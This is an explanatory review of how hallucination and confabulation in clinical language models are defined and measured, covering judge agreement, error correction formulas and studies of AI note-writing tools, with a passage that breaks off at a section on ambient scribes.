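# Confabulation and hallucination rates in clinical language models: how they are measured, and whether multi-agent designs and citation reduce them

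## What counts as a confabulation in medical text?

When a large language model states as fact something that is untrue, or that nothing in its sources supports, computer scientists usually call the statement a hallucination. Some doctors prefer confabulation, a term from psychiatry. Medical papers on systems such as ChatGPT use both terms, sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for two different faults. Published rates for medical tasks range from under 2% to over 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted.

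### How a model writes, and why it guesses

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the prompt and the text so far, and picks one partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probabilities come from training. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to make its answers more useful and accurate (post-training). Without a search tool, a model asked for the maximum dose of paracetamol doesn't look it up but relies on what it retained from training. A model writing a clinic note has the consultation transcript in its prompt, but it generates the note in the same way, so it can write "chest clear" because the phrase is likely in a clinic note, even if the doctor never listened to the chest.

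Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why a model that lacks a fact tends to guess. They asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They prove that a pretrained model's error rate in writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, so long as its probabilities are well calibrated and wrong answers far outnumber right ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has no way to judge the ones its training text never covered. If a fifth of the birthday facts in that text occur exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no mistakes. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but developers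 compare models on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones they examined give no credit for that answer, so only a guess can score. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The dose of a rarely prescribed drug seems much like a birthday, because it is hard to infer from other facts, though medicine as a whole has far more pattern to it.

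Whether an output is wrong depends on the reference standard it is checked against, which may be a patient's record, a guideline or an expert's judgement. Faithfulness is agreement with the source in the model's prompt. A visit note is unfaithful if it lists a penicillin allergy when the patient said on the recording that she had none. Factuality is agreement with established medical knowledge. The statement that antibiotics cure influenza is not factual, whatever the record contains. A text can pass one check and fail the other, as when a summary faithfully copies a mistaken diagnosis from an old letter. An omission is a failure to state something important. If a discharge letter does not mention that the ward stopped the patient's warfarin, the family doctor may go on prescribing it, even if every sentence in the letter is true.

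Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and multi-agent systems are often proposed as remedies. In RAG, software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt before the model answers. For a question about sepsis, the prompt might include the hospital's own sepsis guideline. A multi-agent system makes several model calls with assigned roles and combines their outputs into one answer. One call might propose a diagnosis, a second might check the proposed drugs for interactions as a pharmacist would, and a third might write the recommendation.

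### The word from psychiatry

*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a man who had memory problems after damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry says he has been married for four months, but he has been married for 30 years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. He has no reliable memory to answer from, so without meaning to deceive, he offers whatever fits the rest of what he knows, including a second invention to support the first.

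Most such stories are plausible, which is why they go unnoticed. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes the case of MG, who told a radiologist, while waiting for his own brain scan, that he had come to the hospital to accompany a friend. The friend did not exist, and the radiologist suspected nothing. Someone who reads a model's clinic note without having met the patient could miss an invented detail in much the same way.

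Smith, Greaves and Panch argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023) that "confabulation" suits language models better than "hallucination". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. A language model has no senses, so they argue that the word describes the wrong kind of process and also hints at consciousness. Confabulation is the production of incorrect details that the speaker does not recognise as incorrect, which seems to them a closer match for a program that completes patterns. They grant that the term is less vivid and that fewer people understand it. Infectious disease physicians also chose "confabulation" in *Black Box Warning* (2023). They asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for a treatment plan for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. The detailed plan recommended starting HIV drugs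 immediately, which a randomised trial had shown to increase deaths compared with waiting.

The objection to "hallucination" is sound, but much of it also applies to "confabulation". Smith and his co-authors define confabulation as producing a false memory without intent to deceive, and a model has neither memories in that sense nor intentions. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, accept this and compare people and models only in their observable behaviour, because both fill gaps with something coherent. They reserve "hallucination" for speech recognition programs, which at least start from a sound signal and sometimes insert words that nobody spoke. In their view, a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is misinformed and has not confabulated.

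Older psychiatric definitions require a confabulation to be false. Bortolotti prefers definitions that require the claim to be ill-grounded, meaning that the speaker makes it without access to the relevant evidence, because such a claim can turn out true by accident. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, a 2016 paper on the theory of memory, takes the same position. The distinction affects how errors are counted in clinic notes. A note might describe a patient as a non-smoker when nobody asked. The description may well be true, in which case a researcher who checks the note against the transcript will count an error, but one who checks whether the patient smokes will not.

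### Two technical senses that pull apart

Computer scientists have since given "confabulation" two senses of their own. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that initializes the model's random draws. In their example, a model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutant of the same protein, even though the instructions are identical. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong, which they attribute to other causes. The definition suits their purpose, which is to detect errors by asking a question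 several times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define confabulation in nearly the opposite way, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They take a question that a model answered wrongly and ask it again under several conditions: paraphrases that add no hint, different instructions, and different settings for random sampling. If the model answers correctly under any condition, they label the error a semantic illusion, because the model evidently had access to the knowledge. If it never answers correctly but expresses doubt under at least one condition, they label the error expressed uncertainty and do not count it as a hallucination. They label the error a confabulation only if the model is wrong and expresses no doubt under every condition. Testing more paraphrases can turn a confabulation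 into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on how many of the correct answers the model cannot reach. In their data, the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases.

The two definitions conflict on the sotorasib question. Farquhar and colleagues count the answer G12D as a confabulation because the model gives other answers on other runs. Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion because some of those other answers are right. If a model instead answers G12D every time, however the question is worded, the error falls outside the 2024 definition but is the central case of the 2026 one. The definitions overlap only where a model is wrong in a different way on each run. In the 2024 paper, one model was asked four times what the protein STARD10 does. It described a different function each time and never gave the right one, which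 is to transport lipids. Both groups would call that a confabulation if no rewording of the question produced the right answer.

In a stock example, people and models tend to answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. De Boer and colleagues list this error among the ways ChatGPT confabulates, whereas Kim and colleagues took the name "semantic illusion" from it.

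The 2026 split between semantic illusions and confabulations is useful in practice. Kim and colleagues used general-knowledge questions to test 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Among the errors they flagged, methods that work from a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions and 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations, which is still low given that confabulations are supposed to come from missing knowledge. Kim and colleagues argue that the gap between the two error types does not simply follow from defining confabulations as errors that resist rephrasing, because the methods saw only the original question and the gap also appears for methods that never rephrase anything.

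When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the wrongly answered questions, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The fall partly reflects the labelling rule, because a question no longer counts as a confabulation if the model expresses doubt even once, under any condition. A doctor who asks the question once, in the ordinary way, may still get the confident wrong answer.

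### One wrong dose

Suppose a referral letter lists "methotrexate 15 mg" for a woman with rheumatoid arthritis but not how often she takes it. A model drafts a clinic letter from the referral and writes "methotrexate 15 mg once daily". Patients with arthritis take this drug once a week, and mistaken daily dosing has killed people.

| Definition | What one would have to do | Verdict on "once daily" |
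|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Compare the draft with the referral letter | Unsupported, since the referral gives no frequency |
| Factuality | Compare the draft with prescribing guidance | False |
| Psychiatric sense, as de Boer and colleagues apply it | Find out where the error came from | Confabulation if the model filled a gap; misinformation if it learned the wrong schedule in training |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Run the same prompt several times | Confabulation if the frequency changes from run to run; something else if it is always "once daily" |
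| Kim and colleagues | Reword the prompt and vary the settings | Semantic illusion if any version yields "once weekly"; confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt |

If the model had written "once weekly", the letter would be correct, but the referral would still not support the frequency. If it had copied only "methotrexate 15 mg", the error would be an omission. The checks in the right-hand column also require different amounts of work. For the first two, a researcher needs one draft and one document. The technical definitions require repeated access to the same model, and the psychiatric one requires knowledge of its training data, which developers mostly do not disclose. This is probably the main reason clinical studies check faithfulness or factuality, whichever term they use in their titles.

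### The words in published studies

Computer scientists use the term "hallucination" hardly more consistently than doctors do. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text models with the word in their titles, all from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 35% of the papers it meant a confident error, which is also how OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains it to the public. In 40% it meant any factual error, even one stated tentatively. In 21% it meant output unfaithful to a source, and in 4% output that contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The sample is small, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

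Two clinical studies from 2026 show how this affects a published rate. In *When AI joins the table*, Dehdab, Afat and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the referral letters of 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, and compared its treatment suggestions with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board. Two sarcoma specialists also screened the outputs for hallucinations, defined as fabricated clinical facts absent from the input, and confabulations, defined as fluent, plausible and factually incorrect statements. They classified two errors as hallucinations: a chromosome translocation that the model named in place of the documented gene amplification, and an operation that the patient had never had, which led the model to recommend radiotherapy at the wrong point in the treatment. They classified two others as confabulations: a PET-CT scan that the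 guideline does not support, and a misreading of tumour markers that doctors had ordered because of an earlier rectal cancer.

The first three cases fit the distinction between faithfulness and factuality fairly well. The fourth does not, because the model misread something in its input. The methotrexate error would fit both definitions, and Dehdab and colleagues use the two words interchangeably in their discussion. A larger problem is that the specialists' count omits other errors that should qualify. They Counted four errors in 138 outputs, a rate of 3%. But 18 of the 64 chemotherapy suggestions scored in the same study received zero points, a score reserved for incorrect or non-standard regimens. A wrong regimen stated confidently is surely a plausible and factually incorrect statement. The study looked for confabulations only among errors that its scoring had not already caught, and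 including those 18 would have put the rate at 13% or more.

Babun and Oluş (2026), in *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, defined confabulation very broadly. In January 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 30 patient questions about sedation, and two reviewers graded each of the 90 answers for confabulation from 0 (none) to 3 (major, clinically misleading). Four answers scored 0, 84 scored 1, two scored 2 and none scored 3. The confabulation rate is therefore 96% or 2%, depending on whether grade 1 counts. That grade covers any "minor overgeneralization or incomplete statement", so it includes omissions. The study also measured omissions separately, with a ten-item safety checklist. The average answer left out 75% of the items, but few patients would expect an answer about driving home to also cover fasting and airway support.

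A panel of ten anaesthetists rated the same answers for appropriateness and gave Gemini's a mean of 4.73 out of 5. Yet even if all four clean answers were Gemini's, the other 26 of its 30 contained a confabulation by the study's scale, so the panel and the scale were probably not measuring the same fault. The two reviewers also agreed less on confabulation than on the checklist, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.67 against 0.90. This would be expected, because judging how misleading a sentence is leaves more room for disagreement than checking whether it is there.

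From here on, hallucination covers anything a model states as fact that is false or unsupported. Confabulation means a plausible invented statement that fills a gap. Where a study uses confabulation in another sense, that sense is given with its figures. Most clinical studies count claims that their chosen reference standard does not support. These are unsupported claims, whether or not they happen to be true and whatever the reason the model made them. Omissions are counted separately.

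## How is a hallucination rate measured?

A hallucination rate is the fraction of checked units in a model's output that are labeled faulty. To measure it, researchers choose a task and a set of cases, such as discharge summaries for 100 patients, and have a model write a text for each case. They split the texts into units, which may be whole answers, sentences or atomic claims (single checkable facts). Then they choose a reference standard and label each unit against it. Every step involves choices, so two careful teams can get very different rates from the same texts.

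### Three ways to divide

Suppose a model writes three short clinic notes, and a doctor checks every claim in them against the consultation transcripts.

| Note | Claims (n) | Unsupported claims (u) | Rate in this note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| B | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| C | 10 | 0 | 0% |

With N for the number of notes, the doctor could report any of these:

| Rate | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
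| Pooled claim rate | sum of u ÷ sum of n | 3 ÷ 35 = 8.6% |
| Mean rate per case | sum of (u ÷ n) ÷ N | (5% + 40% + 0%) ÷ 3 = 15% |
| Share of notes with at least one error | notes with u above 0 ÷ N | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% |

The pooled rate gives every claim the same weight, which means that longer notes affect it more. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a pooled rate, but counts sentences instead of claims. The mean per case weights all notes equally, so the two errors in the five-claim note raise it. The share of notes with an error is closest to what a doctor who signs them needs to know, but it depends heavily on note length. If every claim had an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, about 18% of ten-claim notes and 64% of fifty-claim notes would contain an error.

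Errors are not independent. A model that misreads the name of a drug may also get its purpose and side effects wrong. A thousand claims from 20 notes therefore tell us less about a model than a thousand claims from 200 notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated checks on clinic notes, allows for this by treating the whole consultation as the unit when calculating margins of error.

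### Supported, contradicted, not found

A judge usually labels each claim as supported if the reference standard backs it, contradicted if the reference standard conflicts with it, or not found if the reference standard doesn't address it. In the methotrexate letter, "15 mg" is supported by the referral, but "once daily" is not found because the referral gives no dosing frequency. If the referral included "once weekly", the draft's "once daily" would be contradicted.

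Researchers disagree about whether a claim counts as an error if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Suppose that the error in note A contradicts the source and that the two in note B are claims the source doesn't mention. If only contradictions count, the pooled rate falls from 8.6% to 2.9%, the mean per case from 15% to 1.7%, and the share of notes with an error from 67% to 33%. The same three notes can therefore yield six different rates, from 1.7% to 67%.

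The argument for counting "not found" is that most inventions fall under it. If a model makes up a penicillin allergy, the transcript probably won't contain a denial, because nobody raised the subject. The argument against is that doctors routinely make inferences. If a patient describes burning stomach pain and six months of daily ibuprofen, a note might include "likely peptic ulcer". Nobody said that in the consultation, but a competent doctor might well write it.

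In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much the hallucination rate depends on what counts as a hallucination. They work at Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. They had a model write notes from 100 consultation transcripts, then had a language model judge the notes under two sets of instructions. When the judge had to flag every claim that the transcript did not explicitly state, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it could accept paraphrases and reasonable clinical inferences, and could look up medical terms and drug names, the rate was 9.1%. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

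The similarity of the last two figures supports the lenient judge less than it seems to, because two judges can flag the same number of claims without flagging the same ones. The company also has an interest in the lower number. Still, the strict rule clearly counted many things that doctors would accept. It is hard to decide how much a lenient rule should accept. This one always counts a specific drug, dose or test with no basis in the transcript as a hallucination, but it accepts standard phrases such as "in no acute distress" if the vital signs are normal. The same leniency could lead it to accept an invented "chest clear".

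The reference standard may contain errors. Researchers often score a model's note against one that a clinician wrote for the same consultation. Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes, from two public collections, with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their standard was strict, and the most common discrepancy was a missing fact, which doctors often leave out legitimately to be brief. But some discrepancies were plain errors, and others recorded a guess as a definite diagnosis. A model's note that reported the consultation correctly would score lower for differing from the clinician's note on these points.

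### VeriFact, from text to verdict

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) automated the whole procedure in *VeriFact*, a system that checks a text about a patient against that patient's electronic record. They tested it on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive care records from a Boston hospital. For each patient, they used two versions of the discharge summary section that describes the hospital stay, one written by a doctor at the time and one generated by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The same model also did the splitting and judging, with different instructions.

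The system works in four steps:

1. It splits the narrative into statements, either by cutting at sentence boundaries or by having the model rewrite the text as atomic claims, each with one subject, one relationship and one object.
2. It splits all the other notes in the patient's record in the same way and stores the results as a searchable collection of facts.
3. For each statement it searches the collection, by meaning and (in the better versions) also by wording, and picks the 5 to 50 most relevant facts.
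4. The model reads the statement beside those facts, labels it and gives a reason.

The labels differ slightly from the usual three. "Supported" means fully supported. "Not Supported" covers contradictions and statements that are only partly right. "Not Addressed" means the record doesn't mention the matter.

In one example from the paper, the system checked a model-written summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. It found 30 claims and labelled 27 of them Supported. It labelled vomiting on admission Not Addressed. It labelled the claim that doctors intubated the man because of worsening septic shock Not Supported, since the nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason. It also labelled a history of cardiomyopathy Not Supported because the retrieved facts did not mention one, although by the system's own definitions that claim should have been Not Addressed. Chung and colleagues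 report that the system often labelled claims Not Supported when clinicians labelled them Not Addressed. The three faulty claims are in two of the summary's six sentences, so the same errors give a rate of 10% by claim and 33% by sentence.

Splitting text into atomic claims introduces errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that they had not shown, including an infection around the eye. The model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no eye infection, although a heart ultrasound does not examine the eye. When doctors' narratives were split at sentence boundaries instead, about 20% of the sentences were fragments, questions or instructions that could not be judged true or false, compared with 0.4% of atomic claims from the same narratives.

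*FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) studied splitting separately. Four models broke 2,168 hospital notes into facts. From the same discharge summaries, OpenAI's o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and the small Llama 3 8B produced 0.60. Medical experts reviewed 20 of the splits and judged only one complete. A claim that the splitter drops is left out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Breaking sound sentences into many small facts increases the bottom number and lowers the rate, although the text is the same.

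Retrieval has an even larger effect. In the best-performing setup for atomic claims, agreement between VeriFact and the clinicians' final labels was 71% when the judge was given 5 facts per claim and 89% when it was given 50, and was still rising. A claim can be in the record and still count as unsupported, or "not found", because the search missed it. The system also treats everything in the record as true, including copied misdiagnoses.

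### How far judges agree

To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues needed human labels. Three clinicians out of a group of 25 labelled each of 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. The majority label became the ground truth, and additional physicians settled the 478 statements on which all three differed. (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, later released a revised dataset of 13,070 statements to match the journal version of the study.)

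On the model-written summaries, pairs of clinicians agreed on 88.5% of atomic claims and 84.7% of sentences, while VeriFact agreed with the ground truth on 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues take this to suggest that the system checks facts better than the average clinician. However, the clinicians' figures compare one person with another, whereas VeriFact's compare the system with a majority vote, which is less noisy. When one of three clinicians dissents, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one person departs from the majority. This implies that the clinicians matched the ground truth on roughly 94% of claims and 92% of sentences, though these figures are inflated because the clinicians' own votes helped form the ground truth. On this evidence, the system is about as good as a clinician on sentences, and there is no sign that it is better on claims.

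Clinicians also agreed much less on the statements that matter most for a hallucination rate. Among atomic claims that at least one clinician labelled Not Supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. The figure is low partly because this selection includes every claim on which they disputed that label. But when one of three clinicians disagrees with the other two, one of the three pairs still agrees, so a figure near a third suggests that all three rarely chose Not Supported together.

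Percent agreement is a poor measure of a detector's performance when errors are rare. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) compares detectors on replies from mental health chatbots. One of them, SAC3, was 86% to 90% accurate even though it flagged no replies, because most replies contained no hallucination. In the same study, GPT models acting as judges missed 90.7% of the hallucinations.

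Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors check 100 claims and each flags five, but only two claims are flagged by both. They agree on 94 claims. Two people who each flagged 5% at random would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.37. *ClinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for medical models that work with images as well as text, also reports 94% agreement between its automatic judge and human annotators on whether answers were correct, but its kappa is 0.87. Right and wrong answers were more evenly mixed in that sample, so less agreement would be expected by chance.

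Kappa can understate agreement when one label dominates. Chung and colleagues therefore use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.93 for the two doctors above, compared with a kappa of 0.37. Readers could draw opposite conclusions about the same pair depending on which number they saw, so a study that prints the full table of labels is more useful than one that prints only a coefficient.

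Clear instructions can raise agreement between graders. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade how much clinical details mattered, the models' agreement (kappa) was 0.18. With a written grading guide it was 0.66, although the second test also used a different pair of models and different details.

Agreement statistics do not show which way a judge errs. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) describes a judge that looked for sensitive diagnoses in generated text. It agreed with a human annotator on 85% of 300 texts, with a kappa of 0.72, which most researchers would accept. But 19 of the 51 texts it labelled positive were false positives, and it missed no true ones, so it reported a rate of 17% where the annotator found 11%. GPT-4o erred in the other direction, missing hallucinations, when Munnangi and colleagues used it to decide whether a note supported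 a fact. It recognised 96% of the pairs that experts considered supported, but 14% of the pairs it accepted were unsupported.

Omissions are harder still for a language model to judge. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by one planted error and tested whether a judge scored the flawed version lower, which would happen half the time by chance. Across eight designs, judges did so for 79% to 94% of added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% of deleted ones. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the best method still found only 37% of the notes with a deletion. An automated study may therefore report few omissions because its judge missed them.

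### Judging without a reference

For many questions there is no patient record to check against, and expert time is expensive, so some methods rely on a model alone. The simplest is to ask a model whether a text is true. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models this way on non-medical encyclopedia passages and quiz answers, half of them with planted errors, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84%, and most of the others scored between 50% and 70%.

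Semantic entropy is the method that Farquhar and colleagues built around their definition of confabulation. One samples several answers to the same question (ten in their main experiments) and sorts them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which another language model can decide. In the simplest version, one then takes the share p of answers in each group and computes

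entropy = −(sum over groups of p × ln p)

If six of ten answers name KRAS G12C as the target of sotorasib and four name G12D, the entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning and 2.30 if each has a different meaning. The method groups answers by meaning because comparing exact wording would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. It splits a longer text into claims, has a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measures how much new answers to those questions vary.

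Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one on life sciences. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. The grouping can go wrong. In one case the model gave a full date in some answers and only the year in others, and the method treated this as uncertainty. Each question also gets a single score, so the six correct answers about sotorasib get the same score as the four wrong ones. To turn scores into a hallucination rate, a researcher would still have to pick a cut-off and check it against labelled answers.

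The main weakness of semantic entropy is that it misses errors the model repeats consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, there is one group, p is 1, and the entropy is 0, the same as for a correct answer that it always gives. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Too Consistent to Detect*, testing four open models from 2024 on science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. The AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The latter result was often worse than guessing because self-consistent errors always score 0, while some correct answers vary a little. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors.

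### What judge errors do to a rate

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsupported claims that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of sound claims that it passes. Together they determine what the study will measure:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Epidemiologists have long used this relation for imperfect medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks 1,000 claims, of which 20 (2%) are unsupported. It flags 18 of the unsupported claims and 49 of the 980 supported ones. The study therefore reports a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the flags are false alarms. If 300 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported, the same judge flags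 270 of them and 35 supported ones, and the study reports 30.5%, close to the true rate of 30%.

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 11% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 4% |

Low rates are distorted most, because almost all the claims are sound and the judge can wrongly flag any of them. This judge would report a 5% hallucination rate for a model that never hallucinated. The measured rate is correct when the true rate is one third, because misses and false alarms cancel out, and it is too low above that. Misses matter less when the true rate is low. If the true rate were 2%, a judge with perfect specificity that missed half of all errors would report 1%, which is only one percentage point off.

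Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend undoing the distortion with a formula from 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which is the same relation solved for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a measured 6.7% this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85 = 2%, which matches the true rate. Researchers cannot know a judge's specificity exactly, because they estimate it from a sample of claims that people have also labelled. If they estimate 94% when the true specificity is 95%, the corrected rate comes out at 0.8%. If they estimate 96%, it comes out at 3.1%. The same errors would move the 30% rate only to 29% or 31%. Estimating a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point either way takes about 1,800 sound claims with human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples,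 about 200 labelled answers are enough for a confidence interval ten percentage points wide, which is tolerable around a rate of 30% but useless around 2%.

Comparing two models is riskier than measuring one, because a judge may be better at spotting one model's errors than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, rates judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 when grading those from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics questions, the same judge scored about 0.65 for both. A shared correction saves labour by estimating the judge's error rates on one model's answers and applying them to both models. In Fiedler's biology test, it put the two models in the wrong order, with a confidence interval that made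 the result look certain. A hospital comparing two note-writing products with hallucination rates of a few percent would need human labels for a large sample of notes from each.

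## How often do models invent details when they write from a patient's record?

Asgari and colleagues, all employees of Tortus AI, which develops note-writing software, found that 1.47% of the sentences in a set of clinic notes were hallucinations, one of the lowest published rates. Writing a note from a transcript should be one of the easier tasks for a language model, because the facts are in its prompt. Writing discharge summaries and answering questions about a patient's record should be easier for the same reason, but studies of tools that do these tasks in working hospitals have found more errors.

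### 191 sentences out of 12,999

Asgari and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to write notes from a public collection of mock consultations in general practice. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, usually changing the prompt or the sequence of steps, which produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors, from a pool of 50, compared each note with its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The rule for hallucinations was strict enough that one reviewer marked a clinical assessment as a minor hallucination, while remarking that it was accurate, because nobody had stated it in the consultation.

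The doctors marked 191 hallucinations and 1,712 omissions, an average of 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note. That is about nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, but the published omission rate, 3.45%, is only about twice the hallucination rate because the two rates have different denominators. The hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, which include many like "Okay" and "Right".

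An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Of the errors, 84 hallucinations (44%) and 286 omissions (17%) were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true per error, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

They also gave the major errors a risk score from 1 to 5, using a grid adapted from safety rules for medical devices. The score depends on how often an error occurs and the worst harm it could do. An error that could kill several patients but occurs in fewer than 1% of notes scores 3, the same as a trivial error that occurs in more than 90% of notes.

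Major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), the part of the note that tells colleagues and the patient what to do next, followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). These figures are apparently shares of all hallucinations. An invented instruction in the plan is particularly dangerous because somebody may carry it out.

The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments, not the error rate of any one system. Some of the experiments went badly, and one produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Another started from a deliberately bad note to test whether a second model call could repair it. In a third, clinicians wrote the notes, and the total seems to include their sentences too, since 18 experiments of 25 notes each make 450 notes. Those 450 notes are not independent, because the experiments reused consultations so that their results could be compared.

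### What better prompts changed

The table gives the counts for four of the experiments, each with 25 notes.

| Experiment | Approach | Hallucinations (major) | Omissions (major) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Structured prompt | 9 (4) | 138 (24) |
| 8 | Structured prompt with a new template and style rules | 8 (1) | 84 (10) |
| 5 | Extract a list of facts first, then write the note | 54 (25) | 235 (47) |
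| 11 | Fill in a fixed data format, with style rules | 3 (2) | 54 (0) |

The prompt for experiment 3 said that every decision was "life or death". The prompt for experiment 8 dropped this warning and instructed the model to use the standard headings for a clinic note, record important negative findings such as the absence of fever, and write "unknown" when the transcript doesn't give the status of a problem. Omissions fell by 39%. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, which Asgari and colleagues report as a 75% fall, but a difference between such small counts could easily be chance. Minor hallucinations rose from five to seven. Because several instructions changed at once, the comparison can't show which of them helped.

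The same pattern is clearer for the prompt with the fixed data format. Between its first version (experiment 6) and its last (experiment 11), major omissions fell from 61 to none, while hallucinations fell only from four to three. Better instructions evidently helped GPT-4 include important information, but there were too few hallucinations to tell whether the instructions reduced them too.

In experiment 5, the model listed the facts before writing the note, and hallucinations rose sixfold compared with experiment 3. A likely reason is that the second step worked from the list, so it couldn't correct facts that the first step had garbled or taken out of context. Without experiment 5, the overall hallucination rate would have been about 1.1%, assuming its notes were of average length.

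### Scribes in real clinics

An ambient scribe is a program that records a visit and drafts the note from the recording. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors tried one in July and August 2024, and it drafted 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports what the doctors found in 356 of these drafts. Each doctor rated drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours later.

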